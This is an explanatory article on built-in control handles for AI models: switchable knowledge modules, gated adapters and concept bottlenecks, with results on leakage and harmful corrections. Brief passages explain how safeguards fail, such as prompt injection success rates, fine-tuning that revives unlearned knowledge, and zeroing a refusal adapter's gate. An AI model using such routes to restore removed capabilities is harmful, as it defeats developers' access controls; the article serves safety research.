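# Building inspectable and switchable parts into AI models for control in deployment

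## What a built-in handle is and what it is meant to do

A built-in handle is a part that developers put into an AI model so that whoever runs the model can inspect, change or turn off that part without retraining. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a virology module, a group of weights inside a language model that holds its specialist knowledge of viruses. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would get the model with the module on, and everyone else would get it with the module off. With the module off, the model should handle questions about viruses roughly as if it had never trained on the virology literature, but remain as good at arithmetic, French and programming. The post describes GRAM, a training method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small, and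 Anthropic has not applied the method to any of its Claude models, so the laboratory scenario is still hypothetical.

Virology is dual-use knowledge because it helps people make vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer with one undivided model can offer that knowledge to everyone or to no one, or can sort customers into tiers that each get a whole model. A switch inside the model would let the developer control access to each capability separately.

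A more everyday use of handles is to correct mistakes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts named findings, such as "bone spur", from a knee x-ray and then grades arthritis from those findings. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that finding and get a new grade. The radiologist and the company serving the virology model are both operators, meaning that they run the deployed model and control its handle.

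### The machinery

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training means adjusting these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a longer account for lay readers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that every layer updates. The list at any point in this process is called the hidden state, and it holds what the network has computed so far about the token and its context.

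Most leading models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token's hidden state separately. For a hidden state $h$, a simple MLP block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot h),$$

where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $v_j$ holds its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that, roughly, lets positive values through and blocks negative ones. The useful thing about this formula is that it is a sum. A developer can append extra neurons to a block and later delete them, and the other neurons in that block go on computing exactly what they computed before. (Later layers do receive a different hidden state, so deletion can still have side effects.)

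The output layer converts the final hidden state into logits, one score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The model's probability for token $i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. A classifier works the same way, with one logit per class.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if $p$ was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A training step uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls. By default, it adjusts all of them, whatever the text is about. Training on a paper about coronaviruses therefore changes the same weights as training on a soup recipe, and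 the finished model has no obvious set of weights that developers could delete to remove only its knowledge of coronaviruses. Developers can change this default by freezing some weights, which means leaving them out of the update.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful and well behaved. Post-training includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. It takes little compute, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

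### Three forms of handle

A part of a model is a handle if the developers chose its label and place and trained the model accordingly, rather than finding the part after training. Three designs fit this description.

A **concept bottleneck** is a layer in which each number stands for a concept that people have a name for. One part of the network, $g$, maps the input $x$ to concept values, and another part, $f$, computes the output from those values alone, so that $\hat y=f(g(x))$. The operator sees a list of the concepts and their strengths. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on the design, gives the example of a classifier for photographs of rooms. The classifier reports "indoor" at 0.8, brightness at 0.6 and, wrongly, "bed" at 0.8. When the user sets "bed" to 0.0, the prediction changes to "living room". This is called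 a concept intervention, and it takes no retraining because $f$ just runs again on the corrected list.

The scheme assumes that the concepts contain everything about the input that matters for the answer. If they don't, the model either loses accuracy or gets the missing information by some other route. Designers sometimes add a side channel to the output that bypasses the concepts, but Koh and colleagues had already noted that this makes it impossible to intervene on a single concept in isolation. Language models can have concept layers too. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the developer's own account of its Steerling-8B model, describes how an operator first looks up which concepts drove a harmful output and then suppresses them while the model runs.

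A **gated adapter** is a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and adds a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, scaled by a constant $\alpha/r$:

$$W_g = W + g\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 contains 65,536. The gate $g$ makes the adapter a handle. At $g=1$ the correction applies in full, and at $g=0$ the model computes exactly what the frozen model would. *SafeRI* (2026) relies on this property to keep harmless requests unaffected.

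The operator of a gated adapter sees only the gate's value, $g$, and a label for what the adapter does, but can turn the behaviour up, down or off, or detach the adapter altogether. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses an access key to set $g$, and the added parts come to about 1% of the base model's size. *CLEAR* (2026) instead uses a small network to compute $g$ from the prompt, so an adapter for refusals turns on in proportion to how dangerous the request looks. This is convenient, but the gate is then set by a detector that can make mistakes rather than by the operator.

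The virology case is an example of the **removable module**. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the paper behind GRAM, add groups of neurons to every MLP block, one group for each kind of knowledge. The output of the enlarged block is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the general-purpose part, which is always on ($m_1=1$), and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 according to whether module $i$ is on. The operator sees a row of labelled switches and nothing of the individual facts behind them. A setting of the switches gives a capability profile, the set of capabilities left on for a given user or deployment. Turning a module off in this way is an ablation, and a developer who wants it to be permanent can delete the weights before handing the model over.

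An adapter can hold knowledge as well as behaviour, and Roland and colleagues compare their own modules with LoRA adapters trained on virology. The main difference is that their modules are part of the model from the first step of pretraining, while an adapter is added after pretraining ends. Only the concept bottleneck lets the operator read why the model gave a particular answer.

### How handles differ from other means of control

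Most safeguards now in use act on a model's behaviour. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers without changing the model. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, which changes its weights but leaves the knowledge needed to comply in place. Roland and colleagues call both kinds of safeguard "behavioral layers" on top of that knowledge.

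Attackers can bypass or remove such layers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that an attacker with ten tries succeeds about half the time at prompt injection, which means feeding the model text designed to get around its safeguards. An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain, which would explain why a little more fine-tuning restores them.

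Data filtering removes a kind of text before pretraining, so the model has no stored knowledge of it to revive. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A model with its virology module ablated presumably has the same weakness, since the design tries to preserve general reading ability. Filtering also yields one fixed set of capabilities, so a laboratory that needs the virology knowledge needs a second, separately pretrained model. Avoiding that expense is the main argument for a removable module.

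Post-hoc unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model through further, targeted training. Much of it only suppresses that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite several results in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning, so enough of the knowledge had stayed in the weights to be recovered quickly.

Steering directions come closest to handles. Researchers search a trained model's hidden states for a direction that corresponds to a concept, then add or subtract it while the model runs, without changing the weights. Knab and colleagues distinguish this approach from a concept bottleneck by how the model is trained. Methods such as concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders look for concepts that a model has formed on its own, and training did not require it to form the one the operator wants. When Koh and colleagues tried to read bird attributes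 such as wing colour from an ordinary classifier's hidden state, they got about 9% wrong, compared with about 3% for models with a bottleneck. That comparison used small image models, so it is weak evidence of how well a large language model's own concepts match human ones.

### Four tests

A developer can give any label to any group of weights, so a handle needs testing before anyone relies on it. The tests should check whether the handle changes what its label describes, whether it leaves the rest of the model alone, and whether the change withstands attempts to undo it and further training.

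For a concept bottleneck, the label check starts with accuracy. If the model's "bone spur" value often disagrees with the radiologist's, there is no reason to expect that correcting it will help. But even an accurate value can carry other information, a problem called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that standard training requires each value to predict its concept but does nothing to prevent leakage. A "bed" value might also encode the colour of the walls, so a user who set it to zero would change both. For a virology module, the check is whether switching it off raises the loss on virology text to about the level of a model that never trained on such text.

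Side effects tend to affect subjects close to the target. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge during the pretraining of a model with about a billion parameters. Compared with an ordinary model, its loss rose by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general ones. Testing only general questions would have missed most of the unintended damage. Some of this damage may be unavoidable because, as Roland and colleagues concede, two capabilities can overlap so much that no method separates them cleanly. A gated adapter has no effect when its gate $g$ is zero, so its side effects depend on whether the gate stays near zero on harmless prompts. CLEAR's gate does this well enough that the model scored about 7 percentage points higher on school mathematics problems than versions with the safety training always on.

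A handle's resistance to attack depends on who is attacking and what they have access to. A customer who can only type prompts cannot reach the switch or the weights. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to bring a missing capability back. An elicitation test imitates this attacker, usually by training the model briefly on the missing subject. If the handle adds a restraint, as a refusal adapter does, there is little to test, because an attacker with the weights can set the adapter's gate to zero and recover the original model. Resistance to attack is hardly a concern for an x-ray model in a clinic.

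A claim that a handle "resists fine-tuning" means little unless it specifies the amount of training and the measure of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, and a model that had suppressed the subject throughout pretraining needed about 2 million. The two teams used models of different sizes and, more importantly, different measures of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical text, which presumably depends partly on picking up the style.

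The last test is whether a change survives the ordinary training that developers keep doing, which can undo it without any attacker. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers applied five common unlearning methods to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters until it answered none of the target questions correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples, and in most cases some of the supposedly unlearned knowledge returned. These models had no built-in handles, and physically deleting a module may well work better. Nobody yet knows whether it does for the virology module. Roland and colleagues tested theirs straight after pretraining, and they say they have not established how it would be affected by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which any model would normally go through before a laboratory could use it.

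## Concept bottlenecks in classifiers: correcting a model by hand

Koh and colleagues built their x-ray grader from an ordinary image classifier, using a method that works on almost any network. They resized one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept, and added a loss that trains each neuron to match the human label for its concept. The network up to and including that layer is the concept predictor $g$, and the rest is $f$. Each training image $x$ needs labels for both the concepts $c$ and the final answer $y$, but the finished model predicts both for new images.

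Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from the labelled ones, and the task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the final answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways, and the choice matters a good deal for correcting the model later.

Independent training fits the two halves separately: $g$ learns to predict concepts from images, $f$ learns to predict answers from the true concept labels, and the halves meet only in the finished model. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on $g$'s predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

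$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ near zero the result is an ordinary classifier, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is the sequential model.

An operator who corrects a concept replaces the predicted value with the true one. In independent training, $f$ is trained on true values, so it can use the correction as it would any training input. In joint training, the gradient of the task loss flows back through the concept layer into $g$, so the concept values can drift away from their labels where this improves the final answer. Because $f$ is then fitted to the drifted values, a true value may be unlike any input it was trained on.

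### What corrections gained

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Each of the 36,369 x-rays had grades for ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The 11,788 photographs covered 200 species and were labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who labelled the attributes often disagreed, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to all its photographs. For example, if most crows were labelled as having black wings, the researchers gave every crow that label.

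Both tasks suit a bottleneck unusually well. Radiologists use those ten findings to assign the arthritis grade in the first place, and after the majority vote each bird species has a fixed profile of attributes. Before any corrections, Koh and colleagues measured these errors on images that the models had not trained on:

| Training | Knees: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
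| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary classifier, no concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors. The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on knees, where the sequential model matched the ordinary one with about a quarter of the training data. The bottleneck did worsen predictions somewhat on birds, though joint training closed most of the gap.

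The researchers then simulated an expert who replaces some of the predicted concepts with their true values. On knees, correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best after all ten were corrected, as expected from how $f$ learned. On birds, the expert corrected whole groups of attributes, because a person who can see the wing will give its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. The expert corrected the groups in random order, and it took several to produce a large gain, presumably because many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

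This example of a correction uses invented weights, but $f$ is a single linear layer, as in the actual bird models. An American goldfinch is yellow with black wings, and a yellow warbler is yellow all over. For a badly lit photograph of a goldfinch, $g$ outputs 0.2 for "black wing" and 0.7 for "yellow wing". Suppose $f$ scores the goldfinch as 1 plus twice the "black wing" value, and the warbler as 1 plus twice the "yellow wing" value. The goldfinch scores 1.4 and the warbler 2.4, so between these two species the warbler has a probability of 73%. A birder looks at the wing and enters "black", which sets "black wing" to 1 and "yellow wing" to 0. The scores become 3 and 1, and the goldfinch's probability rises to 88%.

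Correcting the sequential and joint bird models requires a workaround, because $f$ takes each concept's logit $z$, the raw score that $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability, and no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training images for "present" and to its 5th percentile for "absent". They suspected that this workaround partly explained why corrections worked less well in these models. When they trained a joint model that passed probabilities to $f$ instead, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

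These gains are probably an upper limit on what a real operator would see, because the corrections came from a simulated expert that never made a mistake. In the bird data, each "true" attribute is also the majority value for the species, so entering it gives the model information about the species even when the individual bird looks different. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by correcting only the attributes visible in each photograph, and they described the bird results as optimistic.

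Koh and colleagues also found that replacing predicted concept values with true ones made one joint knee model slightly worse. That model used $\lambda=0.01$, which put nearly all the weight on the final grade. Knee models with a linear $f$ also gained less from corrections than those with a small multi-layer $f$, even though their accuracy beforehand was about the same. The researchers could not explain this. Good concept and task accuracy evidently don't guarantee that corrections will work.

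### How a right correction can produce a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives each x-ray a score $c$ for "bone spur", which should be 1 if there is a spur and 0 if not, and then computes the arthritis grade as $5c-2$. Two patients have a spur, but the first has grade 1 and the second has grade 0. After joint training, $g$ happens to give the first patient a score of 0.6 and the second a score of 0.4, so the predicted grades are 1 and 0, which are both correct.

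A radiologist looking at the first x-ray sees an obvious spur whose score is only 0.6 and corrects the score to 1. The model now outputs $5\times1-2=3$. The squared error rises from 0 to $(3-1)^2=4$, although the radiologist was right about the spur.

The trouble is that the gap between 0.6 and 0.4 stood for the severity of the disease, about which "spur present" says nothing here. This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two kinds of it, using mutual information: $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. Task leakage means that the predicted value $\hat c_i$ of a concept carries more information about the answer than the true value does,

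$$I(\hat c_i;\,y)>I(c_i;\,y).$$

With the two patients, the true value is 1 for both and gives no help in telling their grades apart, while the score tells them apart perfectly. Leakage between concepts means that $\hat c_i$ carries more information about some other concept $c_j$ than the true $c_i$ does,

$$I(\hat c_i;\,c_j)>I(c_i;\,c_j).$$

For instance, a room classifier's "bed" score might rise and fall with the photograph's brightness, which is a separate concept on the list.

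### Evidence that leakage happens

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compared jointly trained knee models that had only one finding in the bottleneck with predictors given the true value of the same finding. No single finding predicts the grade well, so the predictors given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models, which had to estimate the finding from the image, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. The single value labelled as one finding therefore contained most of the network's information about the grade.

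The comparison by Margeloiu and colleagues also explains why corrections helped the knee models so much. Given the true values of all ten findings, the same kind of predictor had an error of only 0.16, so most of the models' error must come from getting the findings wrong. The researchers also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a neuron, and found that the neuron for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird rather than the wing in both independent and joint models. This evidence is weaker because they doubted that existing saliency methods suit concept layers.

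Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, and suggested that independent training might be the only mode that makes the concepts encode only what they are meant to. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained $g$ to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image. They then froze $g$ and trained $f$ to predict whether each digit was odd or even from the two concept scores alone. Accuracy should have been about 50%, but it was 69%.

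The scores were informative because they were probabilities. The probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and this distance differs from digit to digit, even among digits that are not fours. For example, a nine probably looks a little more like a four than a zero does. $f$ can learn from such differences, and any bottleneck that passes on graded scores will contain them.

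Missing concepts make this worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two of them held, and labelled only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A model given only the true values of the two labelled concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, and each of its two neurons predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers then added an unlabelled neuron, hoping that it would encode the missing concept and that the labelled neurons would no longer do so. This worked in only some training runs, and sometimes the added neuron encoded the labelled concepts instead.

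The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, while rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts. But rounding doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount of information about simple images, because each concept divides the images differently.

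### Training the leakage away

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes adding a third term to the training loss. The term penalises each concept's neuron for departing from the output that a small function predicts from the concept's label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is $+3$ if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent, so the term amounts to the squared distance from the target. This reduces the mutual information $I(\hat c_i;\,x\mid c_i)$, which is what the neuron reveals about the image beyond the concept itself. Training also adds random noise to every neuron's output, which should blur small differences that remain.

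For the two patients with bone spurs, this term would pull both scores towards $+3$. Then $f$ could no longer distinguish the patients by their spur scores, so it could not learn a rule that a correction would break. The correction would also be well defined. To mark a spur as present, an operator would set the neuron to $+3$, the value used as the target in training, without needing percentiles. But the spur scores would no longer carry information about severity. Unless another concept supplied it, the model would have to give both patients the same grade and would be wrong about at least one.

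Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalised the information that the concept layer carries about the image while rewarding information about the answer. They added this penalty to six kinds of concept bottleneck and tested them on three sets of images. In a jointly trained model with graded concept scores, tested on birds, the penalty cut the leakage score for impurities within single concepts from 4.69 to about 2.0. A second score, for impurities spread over several concepts, fell only from 66 to 62. The penalty also made corrections more dependable, as accuracy rose with each group of concepts the researchers corrected, whereas it dipped partway through in the joint models without the penalty.

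The improvement in the correction curves is the most useful of these results for an operator. The rest are harder to interpret. With the penalty, bird accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, but Koh and colleagues' original joint model scored about 80% with its own training set-up, so differences in training matter more than the penalty does. On a set of animal photographs, the penalty left accuracy about the same and sometimes lowered it. More puzzling, Galliamov and colleagues found that the concept layers of plain bottlenecks carried less information about the image than those of bottlenecks trained with the penalty. They suggest that a plain bottleneck discards useful information along with the noise. That may be so, but the penalty can't be working simply by removing information.

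They also removed the most predictive half of the concepts, which raised the leakage score for single concepts to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. The penalty reduces leakage, but a good list of concepts evidently reduces it far more.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Good concept sets are hard to build because labelling is expensive and developers rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need. A concept set is incomplete when the image contains information about the answer that the concepts lack, or, formally, when $I(y;\,x\mid c)>0$. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of an animal classifier without the concept "scales", which will struggle to recognise reptiles however well it predicts everything else.

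To show how much missing concepts can lower a model's accuracy without leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained bottleneck got the species right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which adds a side channel of 500 unlabelled neurons that could carry any useful information, got it right 73.3% of the time. The two models predicted the 22 named concepts about equally well, so the side channel had not made the hybrid model's concept predictions less accurate.

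Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel undermines corrections, and the accuracy of a hybrid trained in the ordinary way does stay flat or fall as an operator corrects more concepts. This is expected because $f$ can get most of the information needed for its prediction from the 500 unlabelled neurons, so training does little to make it rely on the 22 that an operator can change.

Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to simulate corrections during training. For each training image, the method replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values, leaves the side channel unchanged, and computes the task loss again. Adding this endpoint loss to the usual ones requires one extra run of $f$ per step. As in independent training, $f$ is trained on true concept values, but it also learns to combine them with the side channel. With a heavy weight on this loss, the hybrid's accuracy rose steadily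 with more corrections, and a few corrections were enough to exceed the accuracy that the independent model reached with all 22 concepts corrected.

Other designs achieve something similar by correcting concepts at random during training. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. A correction swaps one list for another, and both can carry leaked information, so the swap doesn't destroy it.

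Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unlabelled part of the model holds all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that the model's information about a named concept is stored only in the part that a correction overwrites. The endpoint loss directly trains for sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation tends to follow because networks are biased towards simple solutions, and it is simpler to store wing colour where $f$ will read it after a correction than to store it twice. An experiment supports this: a network trained with the endpoint loss but no concept loss still came to represent the concepts in the neurons that training had overwritten, with an average AUC of 0.81.

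To test whether a leaky model is still interpretable, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. The hybrid and the independent model had 4.3 of the five in common on average, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). So the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way. But comparing five weights out of 522 reveals little about the combined contribution of the other 500 neurons, which the 26-point gain in accuracy must largely come from. An operator who reads the 22 concepts therefore gets only a partial explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but argues that a leak-free model with the same incomplete list can't explain the missing part either, and gets many more answers wrong.

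That is a fair reply if the operator mainly wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them. It is less convincing if the bottleneck is meant to stop anything outside the list from affecting the answer, as it might be for a bank that must not use certain information about its customers. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not address the worry that leakage makes corrections less reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

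### Harm from partial corrections

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, do not make corrections safe. It defines intervention harm as the increase in average loss from replacing some predicted concepts with true ones. Even if a model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can cause arbitrarily large harm.

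The proof constructs an example in which the right answer is $C+bU$, where $C$ is a named concept, $U$ is an unlabelled factor, both are 0 or 1, and $b$ is a large number. The side channel stores one bit, which records whether $U$ differs from the predicted value of $C$, and $f$ recovers $U$ from that bit and the predicted value. If the model gets $C$ wrong, $f$ still recovers $U$ correctly, because the bit was computed from the same wrong value, and the answer is off by only 1. If the operator then corrects $C$, the bit doesn't change, so $f$ gets $U$ wrong and the answer is off by $b$. With $b=10$ and a concept that is wrong 1% of the time, correcting the errors raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1.

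The example is contrived, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such a model. Espinosa Zarlenga had also acknowledged that no property of the concept layer can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on $f$. The proof adds an explanation of how corrections can fail. The function $f$ may depend on the *combination* of the predicted concepts, including their mistakes, and the side channel, but a correction changes only the concepts.

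The same thing can happen between named concepts, which matters because operators rarely correct all of them. The endpoint loss only covers the case where every concept is right. With 50 concepts, there are $2^{50}$ combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts, and an operator who corrects only three produces a combination that the endpoint loss doesn't constrain.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. During training, they pick a random set $S$ of concepts to correct, then one more concept $i$, and compute

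$$\big[\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big]_+ ,$$

where $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. If the extra correction helps or makes no difference, there is no penalty. The gradient of this loss changes $f$ and the side channel but does not pass back through the concept predictions. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts themselves.

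The bird test used 80 lists of 50 attributes, with three hybrid models trained on each list: one with neither loss, one with the endpoint loss, and one with both. The concepts were then corrected one by one in 512 random orders. In models trained with neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one state that was worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic loss cut this to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction was about 78% for all three, though concept predictions were slightly less accurate with the new losses. Correction also tended to do more harm with lists that left more about the species unexplained, which fits the argument about incomplete sets.

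Those percentages sound worse than they are, because Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any point. With the endpoint loss alone, the loss at the worst point along the sampled orders was on average 0.0054 higher than at the start, which lowers the probability given to the right species by about half a percent (from 60% to 59.7%, say). The monotonic loss reduced this increase to 0.0004. These figures are averages over all the test images, so they could include a few photographs on which a correction did serious damage.

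The small benefit from correcting every concept matters as much as the harm. In the model with the endpoint loss, fixing all 50 concepts would have improved the average loss by only 0.0019, presumably because the side channel already supplied most of what the concepts could add. In the knee experiment, by contrast, two corrections removed about a quarter of the error. A low harm score is therefore not enough to show that an operator can control the model by correcting its concepts. If $f$ ignored the named concepts completely, corrections would change nothing, so they could never do harm and the monotonic loss would be exactly zero.

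A developer can check for both problems by plotting accuracy against the number of corrections, applied in the order people would actually make them. Verghese and colleagues used random orders, and they note that real operators will follow their own policy. A radiologist would probably start with the finding that looks most obviously wrong, and $f$ is most likely to have adapted to the mistake in those cases.

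## Adding a layer of named concepts to a language model

The knee and bird classifiers choose among a limited set of answers, so ten or a hundred concepts can hold most of the information they need. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and the right choice depends on grammar, spelling, facts and the topic of the previous sentence. Nobody could write a list of concepts that covers all this, so in practice a concept layer for text generation needs a side channel. The difficulty is then getting the model to use its named concepts at all, when it could get the same information through the side channel.

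In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built concept layers for text classification and text generation. The classifier has no side channel and is notable mainly because it needs no human concept labels. The generator has a side channel and a method for keeping concept information out of that channel. For both, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model together with the new layer.

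### Classifying text without human labels

Koh and colleagues relied on people to label every concept, while Sun and colleagues used two existing models. For a set of Yelp reviews, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of positive and of negative reviews, and got 248. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then scored each review against each concept. This took about 1.6 hours for 560,000 reviews, whereas asking a language model about every pair of text and concept took 8.8 hours for 1,000 texts.

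The researchers then corrected the scores by setting a score to zero if it was negative or if ChatGPT had proposed the concept for the opposite kind of review. They trained the concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores. Finally, they fitted a linear layer from concepts to classes, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that a person can read the rest.

On four datasets, the classifier came within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and it was slightly better on two of them. The correction step accounts for about 3.5 points of its accuracy on average, but this gain calls for caution because the step uses the right answer to edit the concept labels. For example, if a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the bill, its training label for "amazing flavors" is zero because ChatGPT proposed that concept for positive reviews. The labels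 therefore introduce leakage, since the layer learns to encode something about the reviewer's verdict under the name of a flavour.

When Sun and colleagues removed the neuron for the concept "overpriced", the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about high prices. It may have misclassified some of the rest, or the neuron may also have represented some general displeasure.

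### Keeping concepts out of the side channel

The generator is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its final hidden state feeds two groups of neurons. One group has a neuron for each named concept, and the other has unlabelled neurons that serve as the side channel. A linear layer then computes every token's logit from both groups.

To stop the unlabelled neurons from duplicating the concepts, Sun and colleagues add a small classifier that exists only during training. It tries to work out the concept from the unlabelled neurons, and its loss falls when it is right. The unlabelled neurons have a loss that is lowest when the classifier gives every concept the same probability. With four news topics, they do best when the classifier is reduced to answering 25% for each. As the two train against each other, the unlabelled neurons lose the information that the classifier was using,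 and the output layer has to get it from the named neurons. The full training loss is

$$L=L_c+L_t+L_e+L_d+\lambda R(W),$$

where $L_c$ trains the named neurons to match their labels, $L_t$ is the usual next-token loss, $L_e$ trains the unlabelled neurons to confuse the classifier, and $L_d$ trains the classifier. The last term keeps the weights from concepts to tokens few and small.

To steer the model, the researchers set one concept's neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text expressed the chosen concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the original Llama 3 had for each token. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

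| Training texts | Concepts | Steering success | Success without the adversarial classifier | Perplexity | Perplexity of an ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116 | 85 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

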